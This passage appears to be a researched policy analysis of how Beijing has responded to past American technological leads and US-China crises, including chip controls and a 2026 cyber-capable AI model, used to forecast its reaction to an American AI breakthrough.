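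Robert Johnson, a State Department planner, argued in 1964 that a few Chinese bombs would not change the balance of power much, since China could not use them without risking its own destruction. He also doubted that the United States knew where all of China's important nuclear plants were. On September 15, President Lyndon Johnson's senior advisers agreed that they would rather let China test a bomb than attack China unprovoked, although they might reconsider if fighting broke out for some other reason. The president also faced an election in seven weeks and was campaigning as the safer choice on war.

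The planner was right to doubt the intelligence. American analysts expected China to use plutonium and were watching Baotou, but the first Chinese bomb used uranium enriched at Lanzhou, so destroying Baotou might not have stopped the test.

Moscow may have come closer to attacking China's nuclear installations in 1969. That August, five months after the ambush on Zhenbao, a Soviet diplomat in Washington asked a State Department official over lunch what the United States would do if the Soviet Union destroyed them. Historians disagree about whether Moscow was serious or only wanted to frighten Beijing into negotiating. If it was a bluff, it worked, because Zhou Enlai met the Soviet premier at Beijing airport in September and border talks opened in October.

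Moscow had good reasons not to attack. China might still have had a few bombs afterward, and it could certainly have fought a long land war on the border. The Nixon administration had also made clear that it did not want China crushed.

Other states have attacked nuclear programmes. Israel bombed reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007, and Israel and the United States struck Iran's nuclear sites in 2025. But none of the countries attacked had nuclear weapons. The United States has thousands, so a Chinese attack on an American AI programme would be much more dangerous than the strikes that Washington and Moscow decided against.

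### From Star Wars to the Gulf War

In March 1983 President Ronald Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative, or "Star Wars", a plan to shoot down Soviet missiles, partly from space. China had so few long-range missiles that even an imperfect defense might have stopped them. Chinese scientists also feared that the research would pull the rest of American technology further ahead. Four of them wrote to Deng Xiaoping on March 3, 1986, and he approved their proposal two days later. The resulting 863 Program, named for that year and month, paid for research in seven fields, including lasers, space, computing and biotechnology.

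China's response to Reagan's proposed missile shield is a weak test of how Beijing reacts to danger, because the United States was then China's partner against the Soviet Union and nobody ever built the shield.

The Gulf War of 1991 was more alarming because Iraq's army had Chinese and Soviet-made weapons, and the Americans routed it in a hundred hours of ground fighting. Only 8% of the munitions the Americans used were guided, according to *Beating the Americans at Their Own Game* (2019), a study by the Washington think tank CNAS. In 1993 Jiang Zemin told the PLA to prepare for "local wars under high technology conditions". Since Chinese leaders thought their region unusually safe that year, they were probably planning for the long term rather than for an emergency.

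Chinese planners also drew a more dangerous lesson. CNAS reports that they decided they would have to strike hard at the very start of a war against a more advanced opponent, because they could not expect to regain the initiative later. So the American lead made the PLA more interested in striking early, but only in a war its leaders had already decided to fight.

### Crash programmes after 1999

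American guided bombs hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in May 1999, and Chinese leaders did not believe such accurate weapons could have struck it by mistake. They sped up work on what the PLA calls "assassin's mace" weapons, which it keeps in reserve to surprise a stronger enemy. Analysts of the Chinese arms industry trace several of these weapons to a programme called 995, named for the year and month of the bombing.

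Between 1996 and 2015 Chinese defence spending rose by at least 620% after inflation, or about 11% a year. CNAS presents this as a patient plan to move from inferiority to parity and then to superiority through espionage, long-range missiles, attacks on American command networks and eventually AI. It concedes that Chinese strategists do not describe their aims this way. Much of the increase might have happened without any American lead, because the Chinese economy was growing by about 9% a year.

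### Missile defence and the pressure on South Korea

In 2002 the United States left the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences and soon began placing interceptors in Alaska and California. Beijing feared that an American first strike could destroy most of its missiles and that the interceptors would stop the rest. It built mobile missiles, which are harder to find, and later built silos in its western deserts. By the Pentagon's estimates, China had just over 200 nuclear warheads in 2020 and more than 600 by 2024.

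Missile defence probably explains only part of this build-up. China's arsenal did not grow quickly until almost two decades after the treaty ended, and China also had to worry about accurate non-nuclear missiles and a possible war over Taiwan.

In July 2016 South Korea agreed to host THAAD, an American system that shoots down ballistic missiles. Beijing objected mainly to its radar, which it said could reach deep into China and help the United States track Chinese missiles. China did little to the United States, but its inspectors closed most of the mainland supermarkets of Lotte, the South Korean company that had given up a golf course for the site, usually citing fire safety. Chinese travel agencies stopped selling group tours to South Korea, and Chinese visitors there fell from about eight million in 2016 to about four million in 2017. China kept buying South Korean memory chips, which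 its own factories needed.

In October 2017 Seoul said that it was not considering more THAAD batteries, would not join an American missile defence network and would not enter a three-way alliance with the United States and Japan. By punishing South Korea, China had responded to an American lead without confronting the United States, but it got only assurances about Seoul's future steps, and the existing battery stayed.

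### AlphaGo and the 2017 plan

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from the Google-owned British laboratory DeepMind, beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol at Go. In May 2017 it beat Ke Jie, the best Chinese player. Two months later China's cabinet, the State Council, published a plan to make the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. PLA writers took the matches as a sign that machines might one day make better decisions than commanders.

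The common description of AlphaGo as China's "Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite that shocked Americans in 1957, gives two matches too much credit. Chinese officials were already drafting AI policy and had read the Obama administration's October 2016 reports on the subject. Losing a board game also posed no military threat, so the episode shows how Beijing responds to an advance it admires rather than one it fears.

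### The 2022 chip controls

On October 7, 2022, the Biden administration barred the sale to China of the most advanced AI chips and many of the machines needed to make them. Three weeks earlier, the national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, had said the United States should keep "as large of a lead as possible" in certain technologies. Beijing could therefore see the controls as an attempt to keep China behind permanently.

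China's first responses were mild. It complained to the World Trade Organization that December, and in 2024 it set up a chip investment fund of 344 billion yuan, about $47 billion. Chinese companies smuggled in restricted chips or rented them in data centres abroad. In December 2024, after Washington widened the controls, China banned the export to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, which chipmakers and arms manufacturers use. China produces 99% of the world's primary gallium, according to The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026).

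In April 2025, China responded to Donald Trump's tariffs by adding export controls on seven rare earth elements, and it broadened the controls in October. The pressure helped make Washington back down. After Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to a truce that month, China suspended many of the restrictions for a year.

This case is the strongest evidence of any in the series that Beijing will hurt the United States directly over technology. Beijing took more than two years to reach an outright ban, and spent part of that time writing the export rules and learning how dependent its customers were. A forecaster who looked only at the earlier cases would have expected more research funding and underestimated the coercion.

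### Claude Mythos

In the spring of 2026 Anthropic held back Claude Mythos, a model so good at breaking into computer systems that people in government and industry regarded it as a cyberweapon. Alarm in Washington and Beijing revived the idea of talks about AI, which had gone badly before. When American officials flew to Geneva in 2024 to discuss runaway AI, the Chinese delegation treated the subject as academic and quickly turned to export controls, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). Sullivan told the paper that Chinese officials see any American proposal to limit a capability as a trap. The two governments still agreed that November to keep AI out of the command of nuclear weapons, and by May 2026 they were discussing an emergency channel.

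Beijing also moved to keep Chinese AI in the country. In April it ordered Meta to undo its $2 billion purchase of Manus, a start-up with Chinese founders, according to Mint's *Beijing meets Alibaba & ByteDance, mulls curbing overseas access*. In early summer the Commerce Ministry met three leading developers, Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai, to discuss limiting foreign access to their best models. Officials also discussed treating the theft of AI technology as a national security crime. The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* says that the ministry had not decided whether or when to impose limits. Zhou Hongyi, the founder of the Chinese cybersecurity company 360, called for a Chinese equivalent of Mythos, according to Outlook India's *China Mulls AI Export Controls as Tech Race With US Intensifies*.

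The best account of official thinking comes from unnamed people quoted in The Business Times' *China is getting more anxious about Mythos ahead of Trump-Xi meeting*. They said Chinese officials feared the United States would use models like Mythos to attack China, and asked why Anthropic would not let China use them for ordinary purposes. Beijing was planning no immediate action against American developers, but was preparing sanctions and blacklists in case Washington acted against Chinese AI companies. These would barely hurt Anthropic, which does no business in China.

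Beijing had retaliated on those terms in June. After the Pentagon put Alibaba and the carmaker BYD on a list of companies it accused of helping the Chinese military, China placed export controls on two American rare earth producers.

### The September dialogue and what followed

Xi still visited Washington three weeks after OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on September 3. American and Chinese officials had just held their first dialogue on AI under the Trump administration, as part of trade consultations in the United States, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Stan's *‘Always under human control’* (2026) cites the Chinese readout, in which Xi told Trump that the two countries could continue the dialogue and work together to prevent the misuse of AI.

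The governments then announced the regular dialogue and the incident channel in nearly identical texts, both printed in ChinaTechNews's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The Chinese text mentions only the risks and benefits of AI in general, so we can't tell from it whether Astra had changed anyone's mind in Beijing.

The planned US-China channel for AI incidents needs a good deal of work before anyone can use it. Paul Triolo, a specialist on Chinese technology policy, says in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on which are serious enough to pass on. He thinks one likely reason to use the channel would be an AI agent in one country breaking into websites in the other.

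On November 16, days before Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department tightened its chip rules, including for overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power. China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures, saying the move broke understandings between the two leaders. Xi still met Trump at the airport with a hug. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* interprets this welcome as an attempt to stop further controls. Xi also told Trump that they should make sure AI stays under human control, according to a Xinhua report quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

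On November 24 China extended its suspension of the minerals ban, but only until January 27, 2027. It kept its general licensing rules and its ban on sales to the American military, according to VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026). China can therefore still threaten to restrict the minerals when the wider trade truce runs out in January.

So far Beijing seems to have used or threatened coercion in response to American restrictions on Chinese companies, not to a better American model. That could change if the American lead grew. Chris McGuire, a former American official, told a panel that China is still close enough to believe it can catch up. ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* reports that a co-founder of Zhipu, the company behind Z.ai, predicted China would have a model as good as Mythos by the end of 2026, and that an American think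 tank guessed February 2027. Beijing's calm response to a lead that might last a year is weak evidence of how it would respond to one that looked permanent.

Treasury Secretary Bessent is less impressed by China's progress. He says that Chinese companies have ordered few of the Nvidia H200 chips they are allowed to buy because China is building its own, and that Chinese chipmakers are probably many years behind (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). He was defending American chip policy at the time, but if he is right, Chinese leaders may lose their confidence once they see how much computing power the next models need.

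### Does Beijing want general AI at all?

Some analysts think Washington is racing China toward a goal in AI that China isn't pursuing. The State Council's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 is mostly about spreading AI through factories, schools and public services. Chinese military writing also focuses on practical uses. *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, Lathrop and colleagues, 2026) reviewed more than 100 articles published in PLA-linked journals between January 2024 and July 2025. Most were about using AI to speed up logistics and "kill chains", the steps between finding a target and destroying it. They included little discussion of the risks that AI could escape human control or escalate a conflict. The paper warns that the journals may not reflect what the PLA actually does.

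On the other side, the Politburo called in April 2023 for attention to the development of *tongyong rengong zhineng*, the ambiguous Chinese term for AGI. Chinese companies have been more explicit. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has said his goal is AGI, and Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said in September 2025 that his company was aiming for superintelligence. Irene Zhang's *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (2026) translates a blog post by a DeepSeek researcher, Liu Shengyu, who expects AI to match his own programming within a year. Liu, who speaks only for himself, keeps working on AI partly because he does not want Anthropic to control the best models.

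The government probably wants mainly useful AI and lets its companies pursue the more ambitious kind. This matters less to a forecast than it might seem, because Chinese officials did not need a theory of AGI to worry about Mythos. They could see what it might do to their networks. But leaders who doubt that AGI is possible would probably notice an American breakthrough late and have less time to consider their response.

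### What eight cases can prove

Suppose each of the eight episodes had the same chance, r, of leading China to attack. The chance of no attack in any of them is (1 − r)^8. Statisticians commonly rule out any value of r that would make the observed record less than 5% likely. The highest remaining value is 1 − 0.05^(1/8), or about 31%.

If the 1958 shelling of Jinmen counts as an attack on an American technological lead, China attacked in one of the eight cases. The highest value of r is then about 47%, the solution to (1 − r)^8 + 8r(1 − r)^7 = 0.05.

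| True chance of attack per episode | Chance of no attack in eight | Chance of at most one |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 92% | Almost 100% |
| 10% | 43% | 81% |
| 20% | 17% | 50% |
| 31% | 5% | 24% |
| 47% | Under 1% | 5% |

Eight peaceful outcomes can't rule out a 31% chance that China would attack over an AI breakthrough, but these limits are not estimates of the actual chance. The record also can't distinguish well between a 1% chance and a 10% chance, a difference that would matter greatly to anyone planning for a war between nuclear powers.

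These wide limits assume that the episodes were independent, but they were not. The Gulf War, the 1999 bombing and American missile defence all contributed to the same long rearmament. Jiang was in charge in both 1993 and 1999, and Xi has been in charge since before the THAAD dispute. If the eight episodes contain only about four separate decisions, the upper limit on the chance of an attack, with no attacks counted, rises from 31% to 53%.

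The cases also differ in kind. Reagan intended Star Wars to counter Soviet missiles, a British laboratory built AlphaGo, and the chip controls were an American attempt to hold China back rather than a new technology. In the 1950s China had no weapon that could reach an American laboratory, so its failure to attack one is not evidence of whether it wanted to. Today it could try to damage a data centre with a cyberattack.

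Some of these faults make China look too dangerous, and others make it look too peaceful. Attacking the United States would have been close to suicidal in most of these years and would still be extremely risky, which is a better reason than the count itself to expect a low rate of attacks. On the other hand, the count includes only open attacks. If Chinese hackers had sabotaged an American weapons programme without being traced, that episode would still appear in the table as peaceful.

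## How has Beijing behaved in crises with the United States since 1999?

China's responses to American technology took months or years, so they are weak evidence of how its leaders act in the first days of an emergency. The Quincy Institute's *Avoiding the Abyss* counts nine major political-military crises between the two countries since 1949. Four confrontations since 1999 are the most useful for forecasters, because the institutions involved were closer to today's than in earlier crises.

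### The embassy bombing of 1999

On May 7, 1999, during NATO's air war against Yugoslavia, an American bomber hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade with five guided bombs, killing three Chinese journalists. Washington said the CIA had picked the wrong building while trying to target a Yugoslav arms agency.

China condemned the attack within hours, and crowds in Beijing were soon throwing stones at the American embassy. On May 9 Vice-President Hu Jintao went on television to support the protests but warned against going too far. The next day China demanded an apology, a full investigation, publication of the results and punishment of those responsible.

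China suspended military contacts and its talks with Washington on human rights, arms control and joining the World Trade Organization (WTO), but it made no military move against the United States. The protests died down after state television showed President Clinton's apology on May 11. Washington later paid $4.5 million to the victims and their families and $28 million for the embassy building, and Beijing paid $2.87 million for damage to American missions. China resumed the WTO talks in September, and in November the two governments signed the deal that cleared the way for China to join. But Beijing still believes Washington bombed the embassy deliberately, according to *China's Military Decision-making in Times of Crisis and Conflict* (Kamphausen, 2023).

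### The collision of 2001

On April 1, 2001, an American EP-3 surveillance aircraft and a Chinese fighter collided about 70 miles from Hainan, an island off China's southern coast. The fighter pilot, Wang Wei, died. The EP-3 fell thousands of feet before its pilot regained control and landed without permission at a Chinese air base on the island. China detained the 24 crew members.

Beijing blamed the Americans that day. American diplomats did not see the crew until the third day, and Jiang Zemin demanded an apology and an end to surveillance flights near China. The crisis ended on April 11, when the United States sent a letter saying it was "very sorry" for Wang's death and for the landing without clearance. China called this an apology, and the United States said it was not one. The crew went home, American surveillance flights resumed in May, and China returned the aircraft in pieces in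 July. Beijing got a letter it could present as an apology but did not stop the flights.

In *Research on China's Behavior in International Military Security Crises* (2011), Zhang Tuosheng, a Chinese specialist on crisis management, considers the 1999 embassy bombing more sudden and serious than the 2001 aircraft collision, but the collision more complex and dangerous. He credits the peaceful outcome in 2001 to dealing with the crew and the aircraft separately. In both cases, he writes, China's policy was to defend its dignity and oppose American wrongdoing while protecting the wider relationship. Chinese officials call this approach "fighting without breaking".

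A smaller incident in March 2009 followed the same pattern. Five Chinese vessels surrounded the Impeccable, an unarmed American surveillance ship, about 75 miles south of Hainan. They dropped wood in its path and tried to snag its underwater listening gear with poles. Only one belonged to the navy, and the others were fishing boats and civilian patrol ships. Washington sent a destroyer to escort the Impeccable, and the confrontation went no further.

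### The exercises of 2022

Beijing anticipated Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan. Xi warned President Biden about Taiwan by phone on July 28, 2022, and Chinese officials repeatedly demanded that Pelosi not go. She landed on the evening of August 2, and China announced live-fire exercises in six zones around the island that night.

China began firing missiles on August 4, 2022, after Pelosi had left Taiwan. Taiwan counted eleven ballistic missiles that day, and Japan said that five had landed in its exclusive economic zone. The missiles China fired in 1995 and 1996 had landed in the sea off Taiwan, but this time, according to Japan, some flew over the island. The PLA declared the exercises complete on August 10. Washington kept an aircraft carrier in the region but postponed a routine test of an intercontinental missile to avoid adding to the tension.

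These exercises were far larger than anything China did in 1999 or 2001, although the PLA still did not attack anyone. Chinese aircraft also kept crossing the median line of the Taiwan Strait, which both sides had mostly respected for decades. This supports Kamphausen's finding that Beijing probably sees crises as chances to change the status quo. Zhang Tuosheng, however, says China has moved from military confrontation to managing crises since the 1980s. His account fits the first two cases better, but he wrote it eleven years before Pelosi's visit.

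### The balloon of 2023

In late January 2023 a Chinese balloon drifted into American airspace over Alaska, and by February 1 people in Montana could see it. On February 3 China's foreign ministry expressed regret and said the balloon was a civilian craft, used mainly for weather research, that the wind had blown off course. The same day, the American secretary of state, Antony Blinken, postponed a trip to Beijing.

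An American fighter shot the balloon down off South Carolina on February 4. Beijing then stopped sounding apologetic and accused Washington of overreacting. It later claimed that American balloons had flown over China more than ten times since the start of 2022, but it made no military move. Blinken met China's top diplomat in Munich two weeks after the shootdown and went to Beijing in June.

### Unanswered calls

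Americans tried to talk to Chinese leaders early in all four crises:

| Year | American attempt | Chinese response |
|---|---|---|
| 1999 | Clinton telephoned Jiang | Jiang did not speak to him until May 14 |
| 2001 | The American ambassador tried to reach Chinese officials | Hours passed before anyone would talk to him |
| 2022 | The defence secretary and the top general sought calls with their counterparts | The PLA did not return the calls, according to press reports |
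| 2023 | The defence secretary asked for a call after the shootdown | China's defence ministry refused |

The delays occurred even though the two presidents had a hotline from 1998. The defence ministries agreed to set up another in 2008. The Quincy Institute's *Preventing and Managing a US-China Crisis*, a manual for American officials, attributes the delays to how Chinese leaders reach decisions. It draws on more than fifteen years of simulations and dialogues with Chinese experts, in which Michael Swaine and Alastair Iain Johnston led the American side.

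In these simulations, Chinese players began by asking who was to blame, whether the event could have been an accident, and how close it was to Chinese territory or an important political date. They would not answer the Americans until they had agreed on the cause, a position, and the outcome they wanted. An early call from the American president can therefore backfire. If Xi has to speak before his colleagues have settled on a position, he may take a harsh one to protect his nationalist credentials and then struggle to back down.

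This explains Beijing's silence in 1999 and 2001 better than its silence in 2022, when it had known about the visit for weeks and had its exercises ready. In 2022 and 2023 it seems to have refused calls mainly to show displeasure. Beijing can act quickly when it has had time to prepare. In April 2025 it took two days to answer Donald Trump's new tariffs with matching ones and controls on rare earths. Beijing would therefore be more likely to respond slowly to an American AI breakthrough if the news came as a surprise.

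Chinese leaders also object to crisis hotlines in principle. Kamphausen finds that Beijing distrusts American proposals for "guardrails" because they seem to legitimise operations it wants to stop, such as surveillance flights near its coast. In June 2023 Beijing rejected Blinken's offer of a direct military line. Anadolu's *Chinese, US militaries hold talks to ‘avoid miscalculation’* (2026) reports that at maritime safety talks in Hawaii in May 2026, the PLA again objected to close-in surveillance.

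After Pelosi's visit Beijing also suspended military talks. The three initiatives that Wuthnow (2022) lists in *How Beijing Approaches Crisis Management* are all meetings, although UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication* says Beijing suspended a hotline. One of the meetings was the forum for discussing dangerous encounters at sea and in the air, so Beijing gave up a way of preventing accidents just as they were becoming more likely. In November 2023 the two governments agreed to restore contacts, but they have made limited use of them.

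China and the United States were negotiating a memorandum on crisis communication in November 2026, and their militaries held another round of maritime safety talks that month, according to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026). This time the United States seems to have caused the delay in agreeing on the memorandum. The White House, the Pentagon and the State Department disagreed about its contents, according to South China Morning Post sources relayed in Report's *Çin və ABŞ hərbçilər arasında potensial insidentlərin qarşısını almağa çalışırlar* (2026).

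### What reaches the top

Chinese leaders may know less about an incident than the officers who caused it. According to the Quincy manual, they probably received limited and distorted information in 2001, because the army and civilian agencies shared little and subordinates were reluctant to pass on bad news. Officers on Hainan had an obvious reason to say the American aircraft had turned into Wang's fighter. American officials said Wang had flown dangerously close to their planes before. President Biden later said Xi had not known where the balloon was in 2023, though Biden had a political interest in saying so.

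Crisis reporting to China's leaders has probably improved since 2001. Word of a military incident would now go from the front line to one of five regional commands, then to an office under the Central Military Commission, and on to the party's Central Foreign Affairs Commission, which Xi chairs. The official who runs that commission's office would probably decide whether to tell him. Insiders say senior leaders can now watch live video from the scene, but video would not help them much in a crisis over an AI model.

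The manual also warns that Xi's purges give subordinates less reason to challenge him. A negotiator who appeared to make concessions could lose his post. If so, Chinese officials may report events faster than they did in 2001 but be more afraid to suggest compromise.

### How Chinese experts think about crises

Much Chinese crisis theory comes from the United States. Johnston's *The Evolution of Interstate Security Crisis-Management Theory and Practice in China* (2016) traces it to Hu Ping, a PLA officer who drew on American Cold War research in the early 1990s. Some of Hu's colleagues complained that his work was too Western. By 2007 an American and a Chinese think tank had agreed on a list of principles based largely on Hu's work. Under these principles, governments in a crisis should communicate clearly, limit their goals, avoid ultimatums and moralising, and leave the other side a way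 to retreat without losing face.

Chinese writers add the maxim "just, advantageous, restrained", which dates from the Communists' dealings with the Nationalists during the war against Japan. It means fighting only when provoked, seeking a win without overreaching, and stopping in time. Johnston is not sure how much it constrains leaders, since they can also use it to justify decisions they have already made.

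In practice Beijing has ignored several of the principles. It moralised in 1999 and was hard to reach in every case. Johnston attributes the demands for an apology to a wish to hold the moral high ground, partly for the benefit of the Chinese public. He adds that before de-escalating, Beijing tends to want the other side to accept responsibility. Two writers at the PLA's National Defense University argue that the normal principles no longer apply once a crisis threatens China's "core interests". These include Taiwan, the survival of the political system and "sustainable development", a term vague enough to cover access to advanced technology.

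### The belief that escalation is controllable

American scholars usually define a crisis by its high stakes, time pressure and growing chance of war. A 2006 study from the National Defense University added that crises are "controllable". PLA writers on "war control" argue that a credible threat to escalate can keep a conflict small, because the enemy will back down once it sees that China is certain to go further.

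The university's 2015 strategy textbook lists eight signals in rising order of severity:

1. Public statements of willingness to use force
2. Preparing weapons
3. Publicised exercises
4. Moving forces
5. Raising alert levels
6. Attacks on the adversary's information systems, including cyberattacks
7. Weapons tests and disrupting the adversary's military movements
8. Limited attacks as a warning

China did not follow this order in 2022, when it launched missiles during its exercises. Johnston thinks anything from the fifth step up could be especially escalatory, because the other side would probably see it as a dramatic change in policy. A Chinese general might therefore order a cyberattack as a warning, and the Americans might mistake it for the start of a war.

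Cyberattacks are a particular worry because the two sides disagree about how easy they are to trace. PLA specialists seem to think tracing is very difficult, so they may take more risks. Many American specialists are more confident that attacks can be traced, so Washington might retaliate quickly. If China tried to sabotage an American AI laboratory in secret, it could wrongly assume that nobody would identify it.

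Kamphausen also warns that Beijing may test American resolve with a wider range of weapons without appreciating the danger. As evidence, he says that Chinese scholars believe "crisis escalation is often the only way to resolve a crisis". But he cites only one article, a study of the Taiwan Strait, and other Chinese experts are more careful. Yu Qiaohua, a crisis specialist at the National Defense University, recommends blockades and even limited attacks as possible tools but admits that they can lock a country into a cycle of escalation. Specialists at a Shanghai institute argue that China cannot turn to force first in a crisis with the United States, even over Taiwan, because it is weaker.

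The Quincy manual finds that American leaders, like Chinese leaders, tend to think they can control escalation, and that both militaries value seizing the initiative. Sharing this belief makes it more dangerous, since each side may expect the other to give way. Chinese leaders have also at times read defensive American preparations as escalation. The United States prefers to position ships and aircraft early to keep its options open, and Beijing tends to take such moves more seriously than American diplomats' reassurances.

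Every crisis since 1999 has stayed under control, as Chinese officials can point out, but luck was part of the reason. If the EP-3 had crashed in 2001 and killed all 24 Americans on board, an apology and a dispute over its wording might not have been enough to end the crisis.

### How much risk did Beijing take?

Beijing took very little risk of war in 1999, 2001 and 2023. It punished the United States by cancelling meetings, complaining in public and, in 2001, delaying the return of an American aircrew. It took more risk in its 2022 exercises around Taiwan, because a missile could have gone astray or ships could have collided, but it waited until Pelosi had left before firing missiles and announced the danger zones in advance.

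These cases are a weak test of how Beijing would behave with more at stake. Chinese writers call the 2001 collision a "quasi-crisis", meaning a sudden event with little chance of war. The academic database that Johnston uses counts neither the bombing nor the collision as a crisis for China. In the crises it does count, violence was China's main response in 50% of those that mainly threatened territory and 33% of the others. This record is much more violent than the four recent cases suggest, but most of it comes from the Cold War.

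All four crises began with an accident or a political act, not a technical advance. Beijing does not seem to have thought its position was collapsing in any of them. In 1999 some Chinese analysts feared that NATO's war over Kosovo was a precedent for American intervention in Taiwan or Tibet, but the government returned to the WTO talks within months. Beijing had more reason to worry in 2022, because it thought Washington was gradually abandoning its one-China policy. It also used its forces more heavily then than in the other three crises, which fits Fravel's argument that China turns to force when its hold on a claim is weakening.

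The Quincy manual describes a "use-it-or-lose-it" fear among some Chinese that the United States will close off their options, so that doing nothing would be worse than escalating. Johnston quotes a similar Chinese saying, that it is better to fight earlier than later, but he finds too few cases since Mao to judge how much it still guides decisions. An AI breakthrough that seemed irreversible could provoke the fear of losing options far more strongly than the 1999 embassy bombing did.

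China's leaders have usually assumed that they cared more than the Americans about what was at stake. Godwin and Miller report that some Chinese consider Taiwan only marginally important to the United States and therefore doubt that Washington would fight for it. China's leaders could hardly assume that Washington would care so little about an attack on an AI laboratory in California.

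## Has Xi Jinping changed China's appetite for risk?

Xi Jinping became party leader and chairman of the Central Military Commission in November 2012. Most of what scholars know about China's use of force comes from earlier cases. If Xi accepts risks that Jiang Zemin and Hu Jintao refused, the older record makes China look safer than it is.

### The case for a break

From late 2013 China turned seven reefs in the Spratly Islands into artificial islands. Xi said at the White House in 2015 that China did not intend to militarise them, but they now have anti-ship missiles, hangars for fighters and runways long enough for bombers. In September 2012 Japan's government bought three of the disputed Senkaku Islands in the East China Sea from a private owner. Chinese government ships have patrolled around the islands ever since, and Japan's coast guard saw them nearby on 355 days in 2024.

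On the night of June 15, 2020, Chinese and Indian soldiers fought in the Galwan valley with clubs and stones, because the two countries had agreed not to use guns near the border. Twenty Indians died, and China later admitted to four deaths. Chinese troops had moved forward at several places that spring, which local officers could hardly have done without Beijing's approval.

The PLA held large exercises around Taiwan after Nancy Pelosi's visit in August 2022, and at least five more by the end of 2025. Some of the later ones followed much smaller provocations, such as a speech by Taiwan's president. China has also become rougher with the Philippines, an American treaty ally. In June 2024, Chinese coast guard crews with knives and axes attacked Philippine navy boats at Second Thomas Shoal, and a Filipino sailor lost a thumb. In August 2025, a Chinese destroyer hit a Chinese coast guard ship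 while both were chasing a Philippine patrol vessel.

The dispute with Japan began in November 2025, when Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi told parliament that a Chinese attack on Taiwan could threaten Japan's survival. Under Japanese law, such a threat would allow Japan's forces to fight. Beijing told Chinese tourists to stay away and stopped buying Japanese seafood. In December, according to Tokyo, Chinese fighter jets aimed their radar at Japanese jets. In January 2026, China banned exports of goods with military uses to Japan's armed forces.

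Xi has been in charge throughout. He removed the limit on presidential terms in 2018 and took a third term as party leader in 2022. China's stronger forces made its recent conduct possible, but a more cautious leader could have used them less.

### An earlier alarm

American commentators were already calling China newly aggressive before Xi took over. Johnston (2013), in *How New and Assertive Is China's New Assertiveness?*, examined seven events from late 2009 and 2010 that they cited as evidence. He defined assertive diplomacy as explicitly threatening clearly more severe consequences than before, and compared Beijing's words and actions with its earlier responses to similar events.

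Johnston found less change than the commentators did. When President Obama met the Dalai Lama in February 2010, China's foreign ministry called it "serious" interference, a milder word than the "crude" it had used in 2007. Beijing made a new threat to punish American companies that sold arms to Taiwan, but Johnston found no sign that it had carried it out. He also found that one anonymous official in a New York Times article was the source of the widely repeated story that China had declared the South China Sea a "core interest" on a par with Taiwan. Mentions of sovereignty in the People's Daily rose from 2009 but stayed below the levels that followed the 1996 Taiwan crisis, the 1999 embassy bombing and the 2001 collision.

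Johnston accepted that China's policy in the South China Sea had hardened fairly sharply, and that its response to Japan's purchase of the Senkakus also met his definition of assertiveness. Dingding Chen and Xiaoyu Pu replied in *Debating China's Assertiveness* (2014) that this definition was too narrow. They have a point, since a country can build an island without explicitly threatening anyone.

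Johnston's seven cases all predate Xi's leadership, so they can't show whether Xi changed anything. They show that commentators can mistake ordinary Chinese behaviour for a turning point when they don't check what Beijing did before. But Beijing has since gone further on at least one of the issues in his cases, by imposing sanctions on American arms companies, including Lockheed Martin.

### The surge that began in 2007

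Andrew Chubb's *Measuring state behavior in maritime and territorial disputes* uses a broader definition, which covers anything a state says or does to strengthen its position in a dispute. 9DASHLINE's *What the numbers can (and can't) tell us* lists his four categories as verbal claims, administrative acts in the disputed area, coercion and the use of force. Comparing each year from 1970 to 2015 with the year before, Chubb found 132 actions that China had started or stepped up in the South China Sea. English-language news covers recent events far more thoroughly than old ones, so he also used Chinese agency yearbooks and chronologies written for officials.

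China strengthened its position in all but four of those years. It pushed hardest in surges that began in 1973, 1987, 1992 and 2007, and only the 2007 surge lasted more than about three years.

| Period | New or intensified actions per year |
|---|---|
| Years outside the four surges | 1.8 |
| 2007–2011 | 4.2 |
| 2012 | 9 |
| 2013–2015 | 5.3 |

Chubb compares Xi's first three years with an average of 5.1 for the period since 2007, which includes those three years. Subtracting the later years from his totals gives 4.2 for 2007–2011, which suggests a modest rise under Xi, but there are too few cases to be sure. The most active year was 2012, when Hu was still in charge and China seized Scarborough Shoal from the Philippines.

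The larger change was in coercion, meaning threats or punishment. Chubb counts 13 new or intensified cases in the 37 years to 2006 and 19 in the nine years from 2007, about six times the earlier rate. He traces the increase to a decision in October 2000 to spend 1.6 billion yuan on thirteen large patrol ships for a new civilian maritime agency. The first ship arrived in late 2004, and the agency began regular patrols of the South China Sea in early 2007, when Xi was still a provincial party secretary. Chubb concludes that another leader would probably not have been much less assertive than Xi.

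Chubb's data are convincing about when the surge began, but less so about Xi. He counts new actions but gives little weight to their size, and the artificial islands were far bigger than anything China had built there before. He attributes them to Xi having more resources than earlier leaders. Chubb also found delays between decisions and visible actions. If a decision made in 2000 became visible only in 2007, the effects of Xi's early decisions might not have appeared until about 2020, but the data end in 2015.

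### More coercion, less of it military

To study what provoked China, Ketian Zhang listed occasions between 1990 and 2015 when other claimants in the South China Sea occupied or built on islands and reefs, or explored for oil and gas. She then checked whether and how Beijing responded. In her theory, China coerces a country when it badly needs to look resolute and can afford the economic cost. It avoids military means when its target could respond by moving closer to other powers, especially the United States. She read 11,621 news agency reports for coverage of the other claimants' challenges to judge how much pressure Beijing was under to look resolute.

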